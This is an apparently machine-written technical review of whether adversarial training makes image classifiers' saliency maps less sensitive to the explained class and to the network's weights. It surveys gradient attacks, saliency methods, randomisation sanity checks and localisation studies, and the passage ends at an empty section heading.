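# Does adversarially robust training make image classifiers' explanations less sensitive to class and weights?

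## What are robust training, saliency maps, and sensitivity to class and weights?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixels and returns a score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image can alter which class scores highest, and adversarial training is a widely used remedy. The scores don't show what produced them, so researchers compute saliency maps, which are image-shaped arrays that rate how much each pixel matters to a class score. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) reported that adversarially trained networks have cleaner-looking maps. Few people have directly measured whether those maps still depend on the class they are meant to explain and on what the network has learned.

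*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a dog beside two saliency maps of it. The map from a network with little resistance to malicious changes is hard to relate to the picture, while the map from a more robust network shows parts of the dog. The robust network was trained with a penalty on large loss gradients, but *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast with adversarial training proper. A map that explains the "dog" score should change when it is recomputed for "cat", and also when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. If the same crisp dog still appears, the map mostly reflects the photograph.

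### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, worst-case change that makes a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known case, in which an unnoticeable change to an image switches a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The change to each pixel value was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

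Goodfellow and his co-authors explained how so little can do so much with a linear score, $w \cdot x$, where $x$ holds $n$ pixel values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign and the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel has moved by more than $\epsilon$, but the total grows with the number of pixels. For a deep network they took the sign of the loss gradient in place of the sign of the weights, which gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

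$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training on a mixture of clean and altered images cut that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from altering the images in the worst direction.

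Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. If $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training, which produces a standard network.

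Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and his co-authors approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
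4. Project back: return any value that has strayed beyond the limit to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then train on the resulting image with its original, correct label.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran PGD for seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. Using several steps also matters because, with a large limit, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

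A robust network is trained to keep its prediction fixed under small worst-case changes, but it achieves this only in part. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a standard network of the same wide design. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the robust network's accuracy fell to 45.8%, so more than half of the test images still had a successful attack within the limit.

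The limit is called the perturbation budget, or epsilon, and it is measured with a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Tsipras and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and others with an L2 budget of 0.314, on pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The L-infinity budget allows all of them to change by 4/255 at once. The L2 budget allows each value to change by only about 1.4/255 if the change is spread evenly, but allows one value to change by 80/255 if the others stay fixed. A finding about networks trained with one budget may therefore not hold for networks trained with the other.

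### How saliency maps are computed

$S_c(x)$ denotes the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, covers the six methods relevant here.

The simplest saliency map is the *input gradient*, $\partial S_c / \partial x$, which measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass computes it. For display, people often take absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. Instead of a logit, some authors differentiate the loss, which depends on the scores of all the classes. Tsipras et al. did this for their pictures.

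*Gradient times input* multiplies that gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, so a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient.

*Integrated Gradients* deals with a defect known as saturation. Take the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods above would rate the input as irrelevant, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

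$$(x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the input differs from the baseline by 2, so the input gets the full credit of 1.

*SmoothGrad* makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes a saliency map for each copy. It then averages the maps, which cancels out speckle that differs from copy to copy.

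*Guided backpropagation* changes how gradients pass backward through ReLUs. An ordinary gradient becomes zero at every ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets the gradient passed back to zero wherever it is negative. The resulting map is tidier, but it is no longer the derivative of the class score.

*Grad-CAM* works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where some pattern occurs. It multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map's positions, sums the results, and keeps the positive part. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out in *There and Back Again* that this averaging removes differences in the gradient between positions, which is one reason Grad-CAM gives poor saliency maps at earlier layers.

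All six methods depend on the explained class only through the signal propagated backward from $S_c$. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also multiply by the photograph, so the photograph's shapes can appear in the map even when the gradient is largely unrelated to them.

### What a map should react to

Three things can change while everything else stays fixed, and a useful map should not treat them alike.

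| What changes | What the map should do | Name of the property |
|---|---|---|
| The image, imperceptibly, with the same prediction | Change little | Input stability |
| The class being explained | Change clearly | Class sensitivity |
| The network's learned weights | Change clearly | Weight sensitivity |

The first row matters in practice. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that people assume an explanation of one input also holds for inputs that look the same to them, and that they will draw wrong conclusions if it does not.

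*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) argues that a faithful method should give different maps for different classes, because different classes usually have different identifying regions. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for the two animals should differ clearly. For two similar breeds of terrier, a large overlap would not be a fault, because much of the evidence for both may lie on the same pixels.

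*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates sensitivity to weights with a two-pixel example. If the score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when they are replaced cannot help anyone find out what the network learned. Scoring sensitivity to class or weights requires further choices, such as which classes to compare and how to measure the similarity of two maps.

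Terminology is inconsistent across this literature. Subhash and her co-authors found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity, and they use "sensitivity" to mean how much a map changes when the image changes. "Less sensitive" is therefore praise in some papers and criticism in others. Input stability is also easy to achieve on its own, since a blank map is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity to class or weights.

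### Robust predictions, robust explanations and faithful ones

Etmann and colleagues define the robustness of a prediction as the distance from the image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. The robustness of an explanation depends on how much a small change to the image can alter the saliency map. An attacker can make the map resemble one they choose without changing the prediction.

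Earlier work had widely assumed that the robustness of a classifier's predictions and the robustness of its explanations rise together. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, using CIFAR-10 and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and the altered image. Increasing the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 10 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 35%. They then attacked the saliency maps, trying to make the map of one image resemble that of another. The attack narrowed the gap between the maps by a similar proportion on both networks, about 40% on the standard one (from 10.4 to 6.2 in their units) and 38% on the most robust one (from 18.6 to 11.6). They also developed a training method that made the maps easier to manipulate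 without changing the robustness of the predictions. So a robust prediction is poor evidence of a robust explanation, and neither shows how a map responds to a new class or new weights.

Faithfulness is a separate property. It is how well a saliency map reflects what the network's output depends on, and a map's appearance is a poor guide to it. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. The edge detector's output can even seem to pick out the object behind the network's prediction, although the detector doesn't use that prediction. Cleaning up a map can also remove information. In an example from *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), removing the scattered background noise from a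 gradient map lowered its fidelity score by more than 82%.

### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that robust training makes saliency maps less sensitive to the explained class and to the learned weights, regardless of how it affects their appearance. This claim can be read in two ways.

On one reading, any method that makes a network ignore small changes to the image also makes its saliency maps more alike across classes and across weights, so the loss of sensitivity is unavoidable. Similar arguments exist for related subjects. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the drop in ordinary accuracy under adversarial training may be "an inevitable consequence" of conflicting goals rather than an artefact of the training methods. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, also call a trade-off "inherent", but theirs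 concerns advice to people on how to get a different decision from a model, such as approval for a loan. Neither argument is about the class or weight sensitivity of saliency maps.

On the other reading, the loss is an artefact of a particular training recipe, a large budget, one saliency method or a similarity score that measures the wrong thing, and a different choice would reduce or eliminate it. A single network that was as robust as the others but as sensitive to class and weights as a standard network would refute the first reading.

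## How are class and weight sensitivity measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

To measure either sensitivity, a tester computes a saliency map, changes the class or the weights, computes the map again, and calculates how similar the two maps are. High similarity means low sensitivity. Some common choices of classes, weights and similarity score give misleading results.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

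Rebuffi and colleagues compared the map for a network's highest-scoring class with the map for its lowest-scoring class. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* writes such a test as a formula:

$$\mathrm{CS}(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_{c_{\max}}(x),\; E_{c_{\min}}(x)\big)$$

Here $E_c(x)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for class $c$, and sim is a similarity score. Rebuffi and his co-authors used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by value and compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The lowest-scoring class is almost never in the picture, so the researchers expected its map to be uninformative and the correlation to be near zero.

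The test used VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer, meaning it gave nearly the same map for the predicted class and for a class with no visible connection to the photograph. Excitation backpropagation, which sends signals backward only through positive weights, did the same. A contrastive version of this method, which subtracts a map for "not this class", scored closest to 0. Grad-CAM and methods that add up signed gradient values across channels had negative scores, meaning that regions that counted for the top class tended to count against the bottom one.

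*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* repeated the comparison on two networks and two photograph collections, using Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks. The averages were 0.99 for guided backpropagation, 0.52 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for the input gradient and 0.01 for Grad-CAM. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, averaged −0.24. A good method must score low, but a low score doesn't prove that a method is good, because a program that drew fresh random noise for every class would also score about 0.

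Comparing the likeliest class with the least likely one is also an easy test. A user more often wants to know why the network chose one plausible class over another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, therefore compared the maps of the two highest-scoring classes. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and computed the share that the two sets have in common:

$$F = \frac{|T_k(E_1) \cap T_k(E_2)|}{k}$$

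$T_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-valued pixels in map $E$. The study drew 1,000 images per network and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test rules out a median overlap of 50% or more. The study tested Grad-CAM and four related methods, all of which build a map by weighting the feature maps of one layer, on standard networks trained on ImageNet. For DenseNet-201, it tested two different layers.

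| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM looks very class-sensitive in the first test and mostly insensitive in this one. This may be partly because a network's second choice is often similar to its first, like the two breeds of terrier. The overlap score doesn't show whether explanations overlap because the classes share evidence or because the method is defective.

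A pass is also weak evidence, because a method can pass with a median overlap of 45%, nine times the overlap of about 5% expected by chance between two random sets that each contain 5% of the pixels. Blank maps are another problem, because their "top 5%" is arbitrary. Williamson and his co-authors note that Score-CAM often produced identical or absent maps in their ResNet examples, yet it passed on ResNet-50.

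The two DenseNet columns come from the same trained network, tested at different layers. In the last convolution, fewer than 20 channels on average are active for a given class, while nearly all channels are active in the normalisation layer. Four of the five verdicts reverse when the layer changes, so a difference between two networks means little unless the tester used matching layers.

### Signs and shared gradients

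Taking absolute values of gradient maps before comparing them, as people often do for display, can completely change their similarity score. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the logits of two classes have gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is −1, and any small change to the image that raises one logit lowers the other. If the tester takes absolute values first, both maps become $(3, 1)$ and the similarity is 1.

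Keeping the signs isn't enough, however. Add the vector $(10, 0)$ to both gradients, which gives $(13, 1)$ and $(7, -1)$. With signs kept, the cosine is now

$$\frac{13 \cdot 7 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{170}\,\sqrt{50}} = \frac{90}{92.2} \approx 0.98$$

The two maps look almost the same, but the class probabilities need not have changed at all. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why. A classifier turns its logits $S_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit has no effect on the result:

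$$\frac{e^{S_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

However, every logit gradient gains the extra term $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function of the image. In the example, $g(x) = 10x_1$, so logits of $3x_1 + x_2$ and $-3x_1 - x_2$ would become $13x_1 + x_2$ and $7x_1 - x_2$. Their difference is $6x_1 + 2x_2$ both times, and with two classes the probabilities depend only on that difference.

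The effect also occurs in full-sized networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, but the alteration did not change heatmaps computed from its probabilities. The effect may also occur without deliberate alteration. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

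Adversarial training doesn't remove this freedom. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is

$$L(x, y) = -S_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{S_j(x)}$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit puts $-g(x)$ in the first term and $+g(x)$ in the second, so the loss stays the same. This holds for every possible image, including every altered image $x + \delta$. Writing $\tilde{L}$ for the loss after the addition,

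$$\max_{\delta} \tilde{L}(x + \delta, y) = \max_{\delta} L(x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the changes that the perturbation budget allows. The worst-case change is the same, and so is the loss that training tries to reduce. Two networks can therefore be exactly equally accurate and equally robust while their logit gradients get opposite class-sensitivity scores. Which $g$ a real network ends up with depends on things the loss doesn't fix, such as the architecture and the starting weights. If a robust network's logit gradients turn out to be more alike across classes than a standard network's, the cause could be a larger shared part that has no influence on its decisions.

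Gradients of logit differences avoid the problem, because the shared part cancels:

$$\nabla\big[(S_a + g) - (S_b + g)\big] = \nabla S_a - \nabla S_b$$

In the example this gives $(6, 2)$ both before and after the addition. To compare classes $a$ and $b$, the tester still has to choose what to subtract from each. Subtracting them from each other is useless, since $S_a - S_b$ and $S_b - S_a$ always have opposite gradients. Subtracting the same third class from both gives their gradients a new shared part, so the cosine would be 0.5 even if the three original gradients were perpendicular and equal in length. Subtracting the average of all the logits is better. With $K$ perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine is then $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand.

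The gradient of the loss also doesn't depend on $g$, because it is an average of logit-difference gradients weighted by the class probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn that it is close to zero when the network is very confident, so noise can dominate it. They also show that adding a tiny, fast ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Logit differences have the same weakness, because a ripple added to only one logit doesn't cancel in the subtraction.

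Researchers haven't settled on one convention. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while methods such as Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Plain gradient methods sometimes did better with one and sometimes with the other. The gradient methods also consistently depended on taking absolute values, which erases the opposition between classes in the example above.

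### Randomising the weights

The standard check for weight sensitivity is the parameter randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map, then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until all the layers were random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps, and small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

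They compared the original and new maps with four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the absolute values.
- Spearman's rank correlation with signs kept.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of matching patches.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

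As a calibration, they compared input-gradient maps with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as more of the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. For one X-ray, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps from a network trained to estimate bone age and from a completely random network.

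For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. After several steps of randomisation, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps of a bird photograph, and three of the four measures still showed a resemblance to the original maps. The fourth, signed rank correlation, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Random weights scramble the signs in the maps but preserve the shapes, which come from the photograph itself. Randomising single layers gave much the same results.

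Adebayo and his colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Both kinds of network fit their training data, so this test compares trained networks with each other. The input gradient again changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed this time, but they still marked most of the handwritten digit as evidence, and a person could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

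### What the randomisation scores miss

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that two kinds of test for saliency methods conflict. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that each method rated highest, one after another, and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, identified influential patches substantially better than the input gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did. Binder and his co-authors concede that blurred images are somewhat unnatural, so this test is imperfect too. But they also found two reasons why randomisation scores can mislead.

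One is noise. SSIM multiplies two fractions for each pair of matching patches $A$ and $B$. The first compares their averages, and the second is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes this fraction very small. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score for weight sensitivity. Input gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics much like those of noise, so their good results may partly reflect speckle.

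Binder and his co-authors wrote about rankings of saliency methods, but the problem also affects comparisons of networks. Noise in a map reduces any similarity it has to another map. A standard network with noisy maps can therefore score as more weight-sensitive than a robust network with clean ones, even if the underlying maps depend equally on the weights.

The other reason is that randomising from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't respond to it whatever the weights above them, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, also help preserve the network's behaviour. When Binder and his co-authors randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with the original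 ones. The saliency map barely changed, which was correct because the output had barely changed.

Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep dominating when the next layer's weights are random. Binder and his co-authors prove this for two groups with the same number of activations, where the values in one are at least ten times those in the other. The weaker group has no more than about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a neuron in the next layer. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

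Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images also matters. A trained network's map of an MNIST image should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too, because the image contains no other object. We then can't learn anything about the saliency method from their similarity. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one.

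They show only example maps, without average scores, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned. They don't show that the method works on ordinary photographs, where its maps also hardly change with the class. More broadly, Yona and Greenfeld worry that the randomisation test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

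### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collects several fixes from earlier work. Testers can keep the signs of each map's values and scale the map by its root mean square, which is steadier than its minimum and maximum. They can also randomise the layers from the input end upward, or all at once, so that no trained lower layers affect the result.

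Hedström and her co-authors add two new versions of the test. One, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), is designed to reduce the effect of noise. It makes 50 noisy copies of the image, averages their saliency maps separately for the original and randomised networks, then compares the two averages. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, as expected from Binder's argument, and hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging explains a small part of the difference between methods.

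Efficient MPRT drops the similarity score altogether. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the fully randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods produced a map with as much entropy as a random one, even with every weight randomised, and no method was consistently the best.

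This version is poorly suited to comparing standard and robust networks. A histogram ignores where the values are, so a highlight that moved from the dog to the grass would count as no change. Dividing by $\xi(e)$ also gives a higher score to a network whose maps start with low entropy, even if the absolute rise in entropy is the same. Comparing smoothed, signed maps after full randomisation avoids both problems. A tester could also compare the maps of two independently randomised networks to measure how much resemblance comes from the photograph and the architecture without any learning.

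## Why are robust networks usually said to be easier to interpret?

The claim started with images in which Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would recognise. The researchers only clipped and rescaled the values for display, so the clearer features didn't come from a smoothing method. They gave no scores and called the experiments "only exploratory".

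They also ran the PGD attack with a much larger limit than in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph on standard networks, but often like a picture of another class on robust ones. The loss gradient is built from differences between logit gradients, so in a robust network these differences must correspond to visible class features. But the pictures don't show how large the differences are relative to what the logit gradients have in common, which determines how similar two class maps look.

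In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained nine robust networks and one standard network on each of three photograph collections. As a control, they also trained a standard network that was deliberately underfitted and about as inaccurate on unmodified images as some of the robust ones. The robust networks' SmoothGrad maps were much sparser than the standard network's and concentrated on the contours of objects. This was still true after the researchers pushed the pixel values almost to pure black or white, or rendered the photographs in another style.

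Repainting a photograph removes most of its texture but keeps the shapes, so Zhang and Zhu also used it to test the networks' decisions. They repainted the Caltech-256 photographs that each network had classified correctly. The standard network still got 16.8% right and the underfitted one 9.8%, compared with 19.8% to 22.5% for the robust networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the two standard networks got about 7% and the robust ones 15% to 21%. Robust networks therefore seem to rely more on shape, and maps that follow contours are consistent with this. But Zhang and Zhu judged the maps only by eye, and an edge detector also draws contours. They didn't compare maps for two classes or two sets of weights.

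More robustness doesn't always make the gradients look better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared input gradients with the direction in which an image would become more probable under the distribution of real images. Their similarity, measured with a perceptual metric called LPIPS, rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment. This comparison measures how gradients look, but not how a map responds to a new class or new weights.

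### Do the maps land on the object?

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine saliency methods on twelve networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were standard and robust versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both clean and adversarially altered images.

Three of the methods were gradient-based: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which here also averages gradients over several reference points. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM used the last layer's feature maps. The other four were perturbation-based methods, which hide or blur parts of the image: RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation.

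The main comparison used 2,000 photographs that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. Each photograph had a single box drawn by a person around the object, covering no more than half of the image. Two scores measured localisation:

- The Pointing Game counts how often the highest-rated pixel falls inside the box.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the map's high values and counts how often it matches the human box. The boxes match if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together.

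The results for ResNet-50, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Pointing Game, standard | Pointing Game, robust | Localisation, standard | Localisation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 64.5 | 86.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.3 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 |
| SHAP | 74.1 | 87.4 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 92.0 | 92.0 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| RISE | 93.2 | 92.1 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
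| LIME | 81.1 | 78.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.7 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 30.9 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.3 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

Across all the architectures, robust networks scored significantly higher with gradient-based methods. The other two groups of methods showed no significant difference. The AdvProp networks generally scored between the standard and robust ones.

The gain with gradient-based methods is large for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but not for every architecture. On AlexNet, the input gradient's Pointing Game score rose only from 76.5% to 79.9%, and the localisation score of Integrated Gradients fell from 43.9% to 36.7%. Among perturbation-based methods, RISE localised objects better on all five robust networks, while Meaningful Perturbation did worse on all five. Part of this difference could come from tuning, since Nourelahi and colleagues chose the settings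 separately for each network. RISE ended up with coarser masks on the robust networks, and Meaningful Perturbation ran for 10 steps instead of 400 or 500.

In a repeat of the comparison on 2,000 randomly chosen photographs, the standard networks did better with perturbation-based methods. This may be because robust networks misclassify more of these photographs (ImageNet accuracy was 56% for the robust ResNet-50 and 76% for the standard one).

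Grad-CAM was better at finding the object on the standard ResNet-50 than any gradient-based method was on the robust one. Robust training made a weak explanation method much better at this, but someone who already used Grad-CAM would have gained almost nothing from it.

Neither score could detect a loss of class sensitivity, because each photograph had one boxed object and each map explained one label. A method that outlined the object regardless of class would not score any lower. The scores would also be poor at detecting a loss of weight sensitivity. Nourelahi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a simple Gaussian blob, which uses no network, reached about 52% localisation on ImageNet. They therefore left out photographs with very large objects, but a map could still score well by following the object's outline.

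Both scores also assume that the network's evidence lies on the object. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) shows that this can be wrong. It uses object outlines to add noise to either the object or the background, and measures how much each harms the prediction. On some photographs, background noise harmed highly accurate networks' predictions more than object noise did. A network's relative sensitivity to the object, adjusted for its general resistance to noise, varied with its architecture and training method. If a network relies on the background, a faithful map should fall partly outside the box, so a high localisation score supports the explanation only if the network uses the object.

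### Radiologists' ratings

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists rated loss-gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI images and 100 CT images of lung tumours. They scored how well each map would guide a radiologist to the correct diagnosis, from 0 for no relation to the disease to 5 for a clear and unambiguous relation.

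The maps came from three versions of ResNet-50: a standard one, one with ordinary adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using statistics from the current group of images, and the dual version does this separately for clean and altered images. Using the dual version brought the adversarially trained network's diagnostic accuracy back to about the standard network's level.

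| Images | Standard | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the best maps' average rating was only between 2, a "doubtful" moderate correlation, and 3, a definite partial one. Ordinary adversarial training barely helped on the knee images, which were also the smallest collection.

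Han and colleagues tested whether training on any kind of altered image would work as well. One radiologist rated maps for another 100 X-rays. Maps from networks trained with weak and strong random noise averaged 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for an adversarially trained network. The worst-case changes therefore seem to matter, although one radiologist's ratings are weak evidence.

The ratings combine localisation with a judgement of usefulness. They don't show that the maps improve diagnosis, which Han and colleagues leave as an open question. They also couldn't reveal a loss of class sensitivity. The X-ray network scores several diseases at once, and its loss combines them all, so the radiologists never saw separate maps for diseases such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. If an X-ray showed two diseases, a map that pointed to both was correct. The researchers didn't replace any weights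 and compare the maps, so they didn't test weight sensitivity either.

### Why Insertion and Deletion contradict each other

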